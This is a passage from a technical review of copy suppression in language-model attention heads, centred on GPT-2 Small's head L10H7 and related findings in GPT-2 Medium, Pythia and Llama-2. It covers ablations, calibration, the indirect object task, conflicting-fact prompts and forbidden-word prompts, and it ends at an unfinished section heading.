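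The examples are ordinary web prose, and in each one a word from the context is a reasonable but wrong guess for the next word. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the logit of "Adobe", and the next word is "passwords". In a text that mentions Beijing, the head lowers the logit of "Beijing" after "A university in", and the next word is "Northeastern". In another, "successfully stopped cocaine and" continues with "alcohol" instead of a second "cocaine".

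The 80% figure applies only to the completions where L10H7 had the most effect, because the sample came from those.

Most of L10H7's effect on the loss is direct. Ablating only the path from L10H7 straight to the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while ablating all the paths through later components raised it by 0.0016. Up to half of that smaller increase comes from paths through L11H10, the other negative name mover, which has less to suppress once L10H7 has lowered a token's logit. An account of what L10H7 writes directly to the logits can therefore cover most of its effect on the loss.

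### What the head writes

McDougall and colleagues computed M for L10H7, using the effective embedding in place of W_E. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was among the ten lowest in its column, meaning that attending to the token lowers its own logit more than almost any other token's. About 0.02% of tokens would meet this test by chance. For 98.86% of tokens, the diagonal entry was in the lowest 5% of its column, a much easier test because 5% of the vocabulary is about 2,500 tokens.

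The effective embedding is a reasonable choice for this model because the later layers evidently work without the raw embedding. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first feed-forward layer, GPT-2 Small's average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

The 84.70% figure is a share of the vocabulary, in which a rare fragment counts as much as a common word. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on OpenWebText, using pairs of positions where L10H7's attention weight was above 10%. For each pair, they measured the direct effect of what the head moved from the source position. The source token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most in 78.24% of pairs. This is only slightly below 84.70%, which suggests that the weights predict the head's behaviour on real text well.

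### Related word forms and function words

The head often suppresses another token more than the one it attends to. In 42.00% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but another token was suppressed more. If this figure refers to the same pairs as the 78.24%, the attended token was the most suppressed in only about 36%.

When the token that L10H7 suppresses most isn't the source token itself, it is usually a variant of it. McDougall and colleagues counted two tokens as related if they differ in capitalisation, a leading space or a plural ending, if they share a root (such as "drive" and "driver"), or if one is a fragment of the other. By these rules, the most suppressed token was related to the source token in 90% of such cases. In about 74% of pairs, the most suppressed token was either the source token or a related one.

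These related tokens are often what the model would wrongly have predicted. In a recipe that begins with "Wrap up the salmon fillets in the foil, carefully", L10H7 attends to "Wrap" and lowers the logit for "wrapping", and the next word is "sealing". In a text about "America's private prisons", it attends to "prisons" and lowers the logit for "prison". When the tokeniser splits "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley", the head attends to "keley" and lowers the logit for the single token " Berkeley". Because the head suppresses related tokens as well as exact matches, McDougall and colleagues suggest calling the algorithm semantic copy suppression.

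Some of this spillover is unavoidable given M's low rank, since related tokens tend to have similar vectors. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It averaged 0.520 between the source tokens and the related tokens that the head suppressed most. McDougall and colleagues consider this too low to fully explain the spillover, but showing that would require a comparison with unrelated tokens whose vectors are equally close. A reader's comment on *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the post that accompanied the paper, suggests why similarity and suppression might be only loosely connected. A token's vector mixes several senses, and the head may respond to only some of them, while the cosine counts them all.

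Most of the tokens at the bottom of the ranking, which the head barely suppresses, are function words, such as " of", " that", " their", " for", " the" and " to". By a looser criterion than the top ten, 92.59% of the vocabulary counts as suppressed. Many of the remaining 3,724 tokens are also connecting words, and few are nouns.

This is partly because each entry in row k of M is a dot product with token k's unembedding vector, so a token with a short unembedding vector gets small entries throughout its row. Function words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than other tokens in GPT-2 Small. Even if the head writes in exactly the opposite direction to " the", the logits of tokens with longer vectors can fall further. The exception probably does little harm to the model's predictions, since an earlier "the" is almost no evidence about whether the next word is "the".

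### Where the head attends

A prediction in the residual stream should determine where L10H7 attends. One can test this on the weights by giving the head an idealised query and an idealised key. If the model is confidently predicting token j, its residual stream should point along u_j, the unembedding vector of j. Let e_i be the effective embedding of token i, and combine W_Q and W_K into a single matrix W_QK. The attention score is then

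u_j · W_QK e_i

Computing this for every pair of tokens gives another matrix the size of M. Row j shows which tokens the head would attend to most while the model is predicting token j. Copy suppression requires the diagonal entry to be the largest in each row, and McDougall and colleagues found that this held for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

A less interesting explanation could produce the same number. GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the vector that represents "love" as an input is closely tied to the vector that represents a prediction of "love". The head might simply attend to any position whose vector resembles the current position's, regardless of what the model is predicting. If so, it should do best when its query and key are the same sort of vector. McDougall and colleagues tested this by using effective embeddings for both, and the diagonal entry's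 median rank in its row fell from 1st to 78th.

Duplicate-token heads show the opposite pattern. For head 3.0, the median rank of the diagonal was 2 with effective embeddings as queries and 1,910 with unembedding vectors. For the name movers, the best median rank with any combination of vectors was 561. L10H7's weights therefore compare a prediction at the current position with the identity of an earlier token, rather than matching tokens to themselves as a duplicate-token head does.

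The indirect object task gives some evidence that this comparison operates when the model runs. The name movers in layer 9 copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where L10H7 can read the result. McDougall and colleagues replaced what L10H7 received from the name movers with their output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The head then attended to "Mary" hardly more than to the first "John", with an average difference in attention weight of 0.08. Adding extra copies of name mover 9.9's output to L10H7's query raised its attention to "Mary", as did adding only the part of that output that lies along Mary's unembedding vector. (The same dependence makes the negative heads react when name movers are ablated, and the two of them account for 39% of the self-repair that follows.)

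### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of L10H7's behaviour the algorithm covers by deleting everything else the head does and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They call this method copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). Its two halves can be used together or separately.

The OV half restricts what the head may write. Write r_s = A_ts W_OV x_s for what source position s contributes to L10H7's output, and û_s for the unembedding vector of the token there, scaled to length 1. CSPA replaces r_s with

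min(0, r_s · û_s) û_s

This ablation keeps only the part of r_s that lies along the source token's unembedding vector, and only if that part is negative. If the head attends to "love", it can still lower the logit of "love", but the ablation deletes everything else the head writes to the residual stream.

The QK half restricts which positions may contribute. At each destination, it uses the logit lens to rank the source tokens by how strongly the model is already predicting them. It keeps the vectors from the top 5% and replaces the others with their averages. In a text of 100 tokens, about five vectors would stay unchanged. At "and" in the example, these would include the one from "love" but not the one from "in".

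McDougall and colleagues then measured how far the model's predictions had moved. Let π be the model's normal probabilities for the next token and π′ its probabilities after an ablation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

D(π ‖ π′) = Σ_k π_k ln(π_k / π′_k)

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. As a baseline, they mean-ablated L10H7's whole direct effect. The share of the head's effect that CSPA explains is

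1 − (average D under CSPA) / (average D under mean ablation)

A score of 100% would mean that the deleted parts made no difference to the predictions, and a score of 0% would mean that CSPA changed them as much as deleting the head's entire direct effect.

CSPA scored 76.9% with both halves, 81.1% with only the OV half, and 95.2% with only the QK half. Almost all of L10H7's effect thus comes from attending to tokens that the model is already predicting, and most of the shortfall comes from restricting what the head writes. The score was higher where the head had more influence. It was 88.1% in the 1% of completions where mean ablation changed the predictions most.

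Some of the 18.9% that the OV half loses must be suppression of related word forms. When L10H7 attends to "Wrap" and lowers "wrapping", CSPA preserves only the effect along "Wrap" itself. In this respect, the figure of 76.9% understates how much of the head's behaviour is copy suppression in the broader, semantic sense.

### What the percentage measures

McDougall and colleagues describe the 76.9% as a share of the head's role, which makes the result sound more complete than it is. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. An ablation that preserved half of every logit change L10H7 makes would therefore have half the error of mean ablation and about a quarter of its KL divergence, for a score of about 75%. A score of 76.9% leaves 23.1% of the KL divergence, which corresponds to a typical error of about 48% of the head's full effect, since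 the square root of 0.231 is about 0.48.

McDougall and colleagues also compared the absolute change in loss on each completion under CSPA and under mean ablation. By this measure, CSPA recovered 45%, a lower figure, as expected, because the measure involves no squaring. An ablation that preserved half of every effect would score 50% on this measure, so the 45% and the 76.9% are roughly consistent with each other.

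The paper gives different reasons for the gap. One is that KL divergence gives little weight to tokens the model gave a very low probability. If the right token is one of these, the head can change the loss a lot without changing the KL divergence. CSPA won't preserve such cases because it keeps only the tokens the model was predicting strongly. Another reason is that L10H7 isn't very useful for many completions. In the 1% of completions with the largest changes in loss, CSPA recovered 73.3% of the absolute change.

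If gains and losses can cancel out across completions, the figure rises to 82%. CSPA therefore preserves most of the head's average benefit to the model, but it is much less accurate about individual completions (45%).

When CSPA was run on other heads, L10H7 scored higher than every other head in layers 9 to 11, but many of the others scored above 50%, which suggests that a high score is not specific to copy suppression. Because of the squaring, a head can reach 51% if CSPA preserves only 30% of each of its effects. The QK half may also be too permissive, since a copying head can attend to tokens that the model is already predicting. L10H7's 76.9% is therefore best compared with the other heads' scores rather than with zero, which makes its lead much smaller.

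### What the query contains

The QK half of CSPA discards source positions whose tokens the model isn't predicting, but it leaves L10H7's attention to the remaining positions unchanged. The score of 95.2% therefore shows that the head's important attention goes to predicted tokens, but not that the prediction causes the attention.

McDougall and colleagues tested the cause with a stricter ablation. They left the OV circuit unchanged and recalculated L10H7's attention to each context token using only the component of the residual stream that lies along that token's unembedding vector. This recovered only 25% of the KL divergence, although the ablation should have changed little if the head attended to "love" simply because the residual stream pointed towards "love".

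The failures often involved names. In the ablation's worst failures, the intact head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the ablated head did. McDougall and colleagues therefore let the query also include the unembedding vectors of related tokens, and fitted a multiplier and an added constant for each token in the vocabulary. This recovered 61% on held-out text. That is an improvement, but the two fitted numbers per token add roughly 100,000 parameters to the ablation, which makes it a weaker test of the original idea.

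Even with the improved ablation, 57 of 6,000 test cases had a KL divergence of at least 0.1 from the normal model. In 39 of those, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues suspect that their ablation misses some instances of copy suppression, rather than that the head has another function.

The indirect object task shows where part of the missing information comes from. L10H7's preference for "Mary" over "John" depends mainly on what name movers 9.6 and 9.9 add to its query. In each name mover's output, the part at right angles to Mary's unembedding vector contributed slightly more to this preference than the part along it. So L10H7's query uses both the name movers' prediction and a second signal in their output, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what that signal represents. The two parts tend to matter on the same prompts, which fits the view that both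 serve copy suppression.

The keys also contain information that the idealised test leaves out. In the completions where L10H7 was most useful, its average attention to the two tokens it favoured was 0.21. Reducing each key to the token's effective embedding changed that attention by a median of −0.09. A better approximation, running the earlier layers with each position able to attend only to itself and the start of the text, gave a median change of −0.06.

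The weights are therefore stronger evidence that L10H7 lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to than that it attends to them because the model is predicting them. A prediction along the unembedding vector raises the head's attention, but it isn't enough to reproduce the full attention pattern.

### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

A different method also traces suppression to this head. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) trains one on the attention output of each layer of the model. Some of the features in layer 10 strongly lower the logit of a token from the context. For example, feature 1610 becomes active because of earlier occurrences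 of "paper" and lowers the logit of "paper". Head 10.7 contributes the most to these features.

This is useful support because the autoencoder's training doesn't involve any hypothesis about copy suppression. It isn't fully independent, because two of the researchers, Conmy and Nanda, had also worked on the original study, and the team was aware of the known head types when it looked through the features. The dictionaries may also miss part of what suppressing heads do. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), replacing the late layers' attention output with the autoencoders' reconstruction raised the logit difference on the indirect object task. The researchers suggested that the reconstruction had lost some of the negative name movers' output, which would explain the increase, but they didn't test this.

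The same paper found that most heads in GPT-2 Small have more than one role. An annotator examined the ten features most closely associated with each of the 144 heads and judged all ten to be related for only 14 heads. The standard was strict and ten features is a small sample, but the result suggests that most heads are harder to summarise than L10H7.

### Entropy and calibration

The worked example suggested that suppression helps when the model is overconfident about a repeated word. McDougall and colleagues looked for this effect across all of GPT-2 Small's heads by measuring how the model spreads its probability.

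Entropy, −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Comparing the entropy of the final predictions with and without each head's direct contribution shows that most heads lower it, as one might expect of components that help the model settle on an answer. L10H7 raises it more clearly than any other head, but L11H10 and L8H10 also raise it noticeably.

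Lowering the top token doesn't always raise entropy, however. In the three-word example, the entropy before suppression is 0.825. Lowering "love" by 0.5 makes it exactly as likely as "war" and raises the entropy to 0.885. Lowering it by the full 1.5 makes "war" clearly the most likely word, and the entropy falls back to 0.832. Further suppression would bring the entropy below 0.825. L10H7's positive effect on entropy therefore suggests that the head usually weakens a leading prediction without replacing it with an equally confident one.

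*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small transformer that sorts lists of numbers and has both a copying head and a suppressing head. Ablating either head raises the entropy of the model's predictions, so the suppressing head makes them more confident, the opposite of L10H7's effect. Because the two heads work in parallel, the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output and respond to an overconfident prediction as L10H7 can.

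Calibration bears more directly on the loss. A model is well calibrated if tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. A calibration curve plots accuracy against predicted probability. McDougall and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing this curve's deviation from the ideal line with that of a model that is always certain, on a scale where 0 is perfect calibration and 1 is complete overconfidence. By this measure, most heads make GPT-2 Small more overconfident, while L10H7 and the other two negative heads make it less so.

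McDougall and colleagues write that removing L10H7's direct effect is enough to change the model from overconfident on balance to underconfident. This is hard to reconcile with the head reducing overconfidence, because removing it should then make the model more overconfident. The sentence probably reverses the two conditions. It is safer to rely on the direction of the head's effect than on the claim that the effect is large enough to switch the model between overconfidence and underconfidence.

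The calibration result fits the loss measurements, because lowering a token's logit helps on average only where the model gave that token too much probability. McDougall and colleagues are careful not to infer from this that L10H7 formed during training to correct overconfidence.

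## Suppression in other tasks, and what only resembles it

L10H7 lowers the logits of the words it attends to, but a token's logit can also fall for other reasons. Copying heads may stop attending to the token, or a feed-forward layer may lower its logit directly. Researchers have used "suppression" and "inhibition" for all of these. To tell them apart, one has to find the components responsible and, for heads, check where they attend and what their OV circuits write.

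### Negative heads that help and negative heads that hurt

In the indirect object task, the two negative name movers of GPT-2 Small, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 Medium and found a negative mover, head 19.1, that improves performance on the task. If Matthew and Robert are at a school and Robert then gives someone a ring, this head attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the logit for "Robert", the wrong answer. It had a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head.

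The difference between the two models comes from where the heads attend. Suppose a head changes the logit of any name it attends to by c per unit of attention and leaves other names alone. If it puts weight a_IO on the indirect object and a_S on the subject, its contribution to the logit difference is

c (a_IO − a_S)

A suppressing head with c = −4 contributes −1.6 if it attends 0.5 to the indirect object and 0.1 to the subject, and +1.6 if those weights are swapped. The sign of a head's contribution is therefore not enough to identify the sign of its OV circuit. A search for negative contributions would miss 19.1 and could pick up copying heads that attend to the wrong name. Head 11.2 in GPT-2 Small may be one of these copying heads. It is a backup name mover that normally attends more to the first mention of the subject and copies it.

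(Head 9.7 of GPT-2 Small may resemble 19.1. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe it as attending to the second mention of the subject and writing negatively, but their main text says that one of the backup heads copies that name.)

Head 19.1 is a suppressing head, but it is less clear whether it performs copy suppression, in which a head attends to a token because the model is predicting it. Merullo and colleagues found that 19.1's query depends mainly on heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9. Two of these attend to nothing obvious, and it isn't known whether any of the three predicts the subject's name.

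GPT-2 Medium seems to contain heads that attend the way L10H7 does. McDougall and colleagues ran their idealised query-key test on all of the model's heads, and the two that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on the indirect object task.

### Anti-induction heads

If a model reads the same 100 random tokens twice in a row, induction heads can predict each token of the second copy from the first copy. Olsson and colleagues found heads in large models that, like induction heads, attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, but lower its logit. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads.

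McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several models, including GPT-2 and Pythia models, on anti-induction with random tokens and on copy suppression in the indirect object task. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads where both were positive, and L10H7 ranked highest in GPT-2 Small on both. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the negative name movers lower the correct token's logit on repeated random sequences.

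The correlation is evidence of a connection between the two scores, because keeping only the heads with two positive scores wouldn't create a correlation if the scores were independent. But this restriction leaves out any head that suppresses on one task and not on the other, and such heads would be the main evidence against a shared mechanism.

Copy suppression can produce the anti-induction pattern even if the suppressing head doesn't search for an earlier occurrence of the current token. Suppose a random sequence contains "seven lamp" and later "seven" again. Induction heads predict "lamp". A copy suppression head reads that prediction, attends to the earlier "lamp" and lowers its logit. Its attention looks like prefix matching, although the induction heads have done the matching. A head that did its own matching would attend to "lamp" even if nothing earlier in the model had predicted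 it.

One could distinguish these explanations by blocking the induction heads' output from reaching the suppressing head's query. A correlation between two output scores isn't enough to distinguish them. Weight tests on L10H7's QK circuit favour copy suppression, but the question is still open for anti-induction heads in other models.

### S-inhibition heads change where other heads attend

In GPT-2 Small, the four *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) make the wrong answer, "John", less likely, mostly by directing the name movers' attention away from it. Their name suggests suppression, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes them as responsible for suppressing the wrong answer, which is a fair description of the result.

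The four heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues found that these heads send the name movers a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which indicates where that name first appears. To measure the signals separately, the researchers replaced the four heads' output with output from altered sentences and recorded the logit difference.

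| Name in the token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The indirect object | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let p be 1 if the position signal is the original and −1 if it is inverted. Let n be 1 if the token signal names the subject, 0 if it names someone unrelated and −1 if it names the indirect object. The logit difference is then roughly

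2.31p + 0.99n

with a mean error of 7% of the unaltered value. Position thus counts for more than twice as much as the name. The position seems to be relative, because taking the heads' output from sentences with longer openings made no difference as long as the two mentions of the subject stayed the same distance apart.

The result for an unrelated name is the best evidence that these heads don't work mainly by lowering the subject's logit. If they directly lowered the logit of "John", their output from a sentence about Peter would lower "Peter" and leave "John" unchanged. Yet with that output, the model's logit difference was still 2.45, or 69% of the original 3.55.

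When both signals are inverted, the name movers attend to "John" and copy it, so the model prefers the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. The name movers' OV circuits are the same in both cases.

An S-inhibition head can also have a suppressing OV circuit, so it can lower a token's logit directly as well as steer other heads away from that token. Merullo and colleagues found three inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium, 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13. Only 12.3 directly lowers the logits of the names it attends to, and this effect is the smaller part of its contribution. In GPT-2 Small, head 8.10 is one of the four S-inhibition heads, and McDougall and colleagues also count it as a negative head because of its effects on entropy and calibration.

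### The coloured objects task

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the heads that solve the indirect object task also solve a coloured objects task. In this second task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. A solved example comes before each question. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

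The model uses many of the same components in both tasks. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list. Three "content gatherer" heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) carry information about that object to the end of the prompt. Mover heads then attend to the colours and copy them, and many of these heads also copy names in the indirect object task. Preventing the content gatherers from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to chance.

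Merullo and colleagues took the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage and found that the two tasks shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Of the other seven, three content gatherers are used only for coloured objects, while three inhibition heads and the negative mover (19.1) are used only for the indirect object task. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the model reuses its copying heads, but not that it reuses suppression, since the tasks don't share 19.1.

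The 78% figure also depends on the threshold, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap. The figure is still much higher than for an unrelated task. When the model had to complete a year range with a later year, only 3 of the 18 components it used also belonged to the indirect object circuit.

The heads that appear to be missing in the coloured objects task are present, but their attention is poorly directed. Head 19.1 puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and typically less than 5% on the colours. The inhibition heads spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, with no preference for the wrong colours. Replacing their output slightly improved the model's logit difference.

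At the last position, the researchers then set the attention of the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 by hand, splitting it equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The experimenters had to know the answer to choose where the heads should attend, so the model didn't solve the task by itself. The result still shows that head 19.1's OV circuit isn't specific to names, because it lowered the logits of colours when it attended to them. It also shows that the inhibition heads can change where the movers attend in a second task. After the intervention, the movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The direct effect of head 12.3 was too small to explain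 the gain in accuracy.

A suppressing OV circuit and a shift of attention can therefore produce almost the same improvement. The separate gains are 28.5 and 31.9 percentage points, and the combined gain is 44.1. If every prompt that one intervention corrects stays correct when both are applied, at least 16.3% of all prompts can be corrected by either intervention alone. Someone who saw only the answers to those prompts couldn't tell which mechanism produced them.

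### A stated falsehood against a known fact

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. A typical prompt is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can copy "Indonesian" from the prompt or answer with the learned fact, "English". They used 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 Small and 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B, keeping only facts that each model got right without the false statement.

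In GPT-2 Small, the four heads that most favour the copied falsehood are the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) and one of the backup name movers (10.10). The two that most favour the fact are the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-ran these experiments in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* to find out how the heads that favour the fact work. They report that Ortu and colleagues called these heads "factual recall heads" but thought they worked by suppressing the copied falsehood. That explanation leaves open whether the heads target falsehoods in particular or suppress anything the model is about to copy.

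The main intervention multiplies a head's attention weight on the false word by a factor α, which scales what the head writes from that position by the same factor. Without intervention (α = 1), GPT-2 Small gave the true answer on 412 of the 10,000 prompts. Setting α to 0 for heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduced this to 65. Raising α to 5 increased it to 5,032, and α = 10 gave 5,274. At α = 100, the model mostly produced neither answer. When random heads in the same layers were boosted by factors of up to 10, the model still mostly repeated the falsehood, so the effect is specific to these two heads.

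None of this requires the heads to recall anything. If a head lowers "Indonesian", "English" can become the top prediction because some other component has already raised it. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing the false statement in each prompt with a true one. Boosting the heads should then do little harm if they target falsehoods, but should lower the true answer if they suppress copies. In GPT-2 Small, the share of true answers fell below 90% at α = 5 and below 70% at α = 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it fell below 70% at α = 10, and most of the other answers were "the" or "also".

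This is strong evidence for general copy suppression in GPT-2 Small, where the suppressing OV circuit of head 10.7 was already known from weight tests. Some of the damage could come from the size of the intervention, because multiplying a weight of 0.2 by 10 gives 2, which ordinary attention can't produce. Running random heads on the true statements would have tested this. But random heads had little effect on the false statements at the same values of α, so general damage probably isn't the main cause.

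Many of the "factual" answers may also be copies, taken from the subject of the question once the heads have suppressed the competing copy. In 62.3% of the prompts used for GPT-2 Small, the subject contains the answer, as "Toyota Corolla" contains the name of the car's maker. At α = 10, the model gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the others. On 45% of those others, it gave neither the true answer nor the falsehood.

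The gap was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where boosting the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40% on prompts whose subject didn't contain the answer. The larger model seems to recall more facts, so it more often gives a right answer once the falsehood is removed.

The effect of wording also fits copy suppression. Even without intervention, GPT-2 Small copies less when the false statement and the question have different sentence structures. When the statement began with "Consider" and the question kept its usual form, the model gave 2,186 true answers without intervention, and boosting the two heads by a factor of 5 raised this to 7,651. Prompts in which the two sentences had the same structure needed a factor of 10 and never reached such a high total, as one would expect if the heads were counteracting a stronger copying signal.

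The heads in Pythia-6.9B are harder to describe with a single mechanism. Head 20.18 strongly favours the fact when the answer is a place or a language, but not when it is an organisation. Heads 18.10 and 24.5 favour the falsehood in some categories and the fact in others, so their averages over the full dataset are close to zero. A head could do this by copying some tokens and suppressing others, or by attending to different words in different categories. Campregher and colleagues examined the heads' OV matrices and found that 20.18's mostly emphasises places and languages. Their method identifies which tokens a head handles, but not whether the head raises or lowers them.

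Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the original results on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, they found that heads were much less specialised for either copying the statement or opposing it, so a clear division between the two kinds of head may not carry over to other models.

### Forbidden words in Llama-2

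A model can also lower a word's score because the prompt forbids that word. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the team that studied indirect objects) told Llama-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully in one word but not to say a particular word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", they compared forbidding "California" with forbidding a wrong answer such as "Florida". On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000.

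They split the model's final residual stream into 1,057 parts: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. They measured each part's direct effect by taking its output from a prompt that forbids the right answer and inserting it into the matching prompt that forbids a wrong one. The 35 parts with the strongest effects together reproduced the full suppression. The number was almost the same in the larger Llama-2 chat models, at 36 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 for the 70-billion one.

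Of the 35 parts, 28 are attention heads and 7 are feed-forward layers. Feed-forward layers can't attend to the forbidden word, so some of the suppression must have another cause, although attention heads may supply the information these layers use.

To test the heads, Tony Wang and colleagues defined an OV suppression score. Let R(i→j) be the log-odds of token j if the model's only output were what the head writes when it attends to token i. The score is the average of

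R(i→i) − R(i→j)

over pairs of different tokens. As long as neither token takes much of the probability, this difference is close to M_ii − M_ji, apart from the base of the logarithm. The score therefore compares each diagonal entry of the token-to-token matrix with the rest of its column, and adding a constant to the column has no effect. A negative score means that the head lowers a token it attends to more than it lowers other tokens, on average.

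The ten most important heads had a mean score of −1.22, compared with 0.12 for the other heads. On average, they put 19.64% of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.86% for the others. Both results are as expected of suppressing heads. However, the score is weakened by its use of raw embeddings instead of effective ones.

The heads also differ widely from one another, which the averages don't show. The most important head, 18.9, gives the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention and has a score of −2.5. Head 31.27, which is also among the 28, gives it only 0.04% and has a score of −0.4. With so little attention on the forbidden word, 31.27 can't be writing much from that position. It must be using information from elsewhere in the prompt, perhaps moved there by earlier heads.

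The heads must be responding to whether the forbidden word fits the question, not only to its position after "forbidden". The top heads attended most to the word when it was the right answer, less when it was a plausible wrong answer such as "Florida", and least when it was an unrelated word such as "floor". The sentence that forbids the word is the same in all three cases, so it can't account for the difference.

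A copy suppression head would behave this way, because its query would contain the model's prediction of "California". But a test on head 18.9 gives a reason for caution. Tony Wang and colleagues took the head's query from a prompt that forbids the right answer and measured its attention to the forbidden word in a prompt that forbids a different word. Prompts with high attention in the normal run tended to have it in this mixed run too. If the query matched only "California", attention should have been much lower when the forbidden word was "Florida". They concluded that the head's attention doesn't depend on which word is forbidden.

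A correlation can stay high even if the level of attention falls, so head 18.9 might still partly match the predicted word to the forbidden one. Tony Wang and colleagues could not fully explain the attention of any of these heads.

Their "California Attack" is closer to ordinary copy suppression. They had noticed that head 27.29 attended to "California" even when the prompt didn't forbid it. With only "floor" forbidden, the model answered the bridge question correctly with a probability of 96.3%. Changing the assistant's description to "an obedient assistant from California" reduced this to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the top suppressing head's output from the original prompt raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%. Restoring the top three heads raised it to 59.9%, and restoring four feed-forward layers as well raised it to 94.3%.

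So the heads suppressed a word that was in the context and that the model was predicting, even though the prompt didn't forbid it. The prompt did forbid another word, and it isn't known whether the attack would work without any prohibition. The attack also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the researchers found no version that worked on the largest model.

Llama-2 also tends to suppress words related to the forbidden one, as L10H7 does. If the leading candidates are normally "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", forbidding "Football" usually makes the model answer "Tennis".

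### One mechanism in several tasks

GPT-2 Small very probably uses the same mechanism to suppress the indirect object, repeated random tokens and stated falsehoods. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 do the suppressing in all three tasks, which have almost nothing in common except that other heads are predicting a token from the context. The model has 144 heads, which make 10,296 possible pairs. Even if only the 24 heads in the last two layers were plausible candidates, the probability of a second task picking out the same pair by chance would be 1 in 276. The analysis of 10.7 on ordinary web text also makes it unlikely that the head uses a separate method for each task.

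The evidence for copy suppression is weaker in other models. McDougall and colleagues found some in Pythia models, but less than in GPT-2 Small. Head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium and the top heads in Llama-2 have OV circuits that suppress the tokens they attend to, but it isn't established that they attend to those tokens because the model predicts them. S-inhibition is a different mechanism from copy suppression, even when a head involved in it also suppresses tokens directly.

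| Case | Trigger | Where the heads attend | Sign of the OV circuit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name movers, GPT-2 Small | Name movers predict the indirect object | The indirect object | Negative | Weights and path patching (Wang and colleagues; McDougall and colleagues) |
| Head 19.1, GPT-2 Medium | Unclear; active when a name repeats | Second mention of the subject | Negative | Path patching and attention set by hand (Merullo and colleagues) |
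| Anti-induction heads | A repeated sequence | The token that followed the earlier occurrence | Negative | Outputs on random tokens and correlation with the indirect object task (McDougall and colleagues) |
| S-inhibition heads, GPT-2 Small and Medium | A repeated name | Second mention of the subject | Varies; a negative sign isn't needed | Separated token and position signals (Wang and colleagues) |
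| Heads that favour the fact, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B | The model is about to copy a statement | The stated answer | Negative in GPT-2 Small; inferred from behaviour in Pythia-6.9B | Boosted attention to true and false statements (Campregher and colleagues) |
| Forbidden-word heads, Llama-2 | A prohibition, strengthened when the word fits the question | Often the forbidden word, but not in every head | Negative on average in the top ten heads | Direct-effect patching and OV suppression scores (Tony Wang and colleagues) |

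## What happens when copying or suppressing heads are removed

Measuring how much worse a model gets when a copying or suppressing head is removed can give a misleading estimate of the head's importance, because later heads respond to what earlier heads write. A copying head can look almost useless by this measure, and a suppressing head can look harmful on one task even though the model relies on it for ordinary text.

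### Knocking out the name movers

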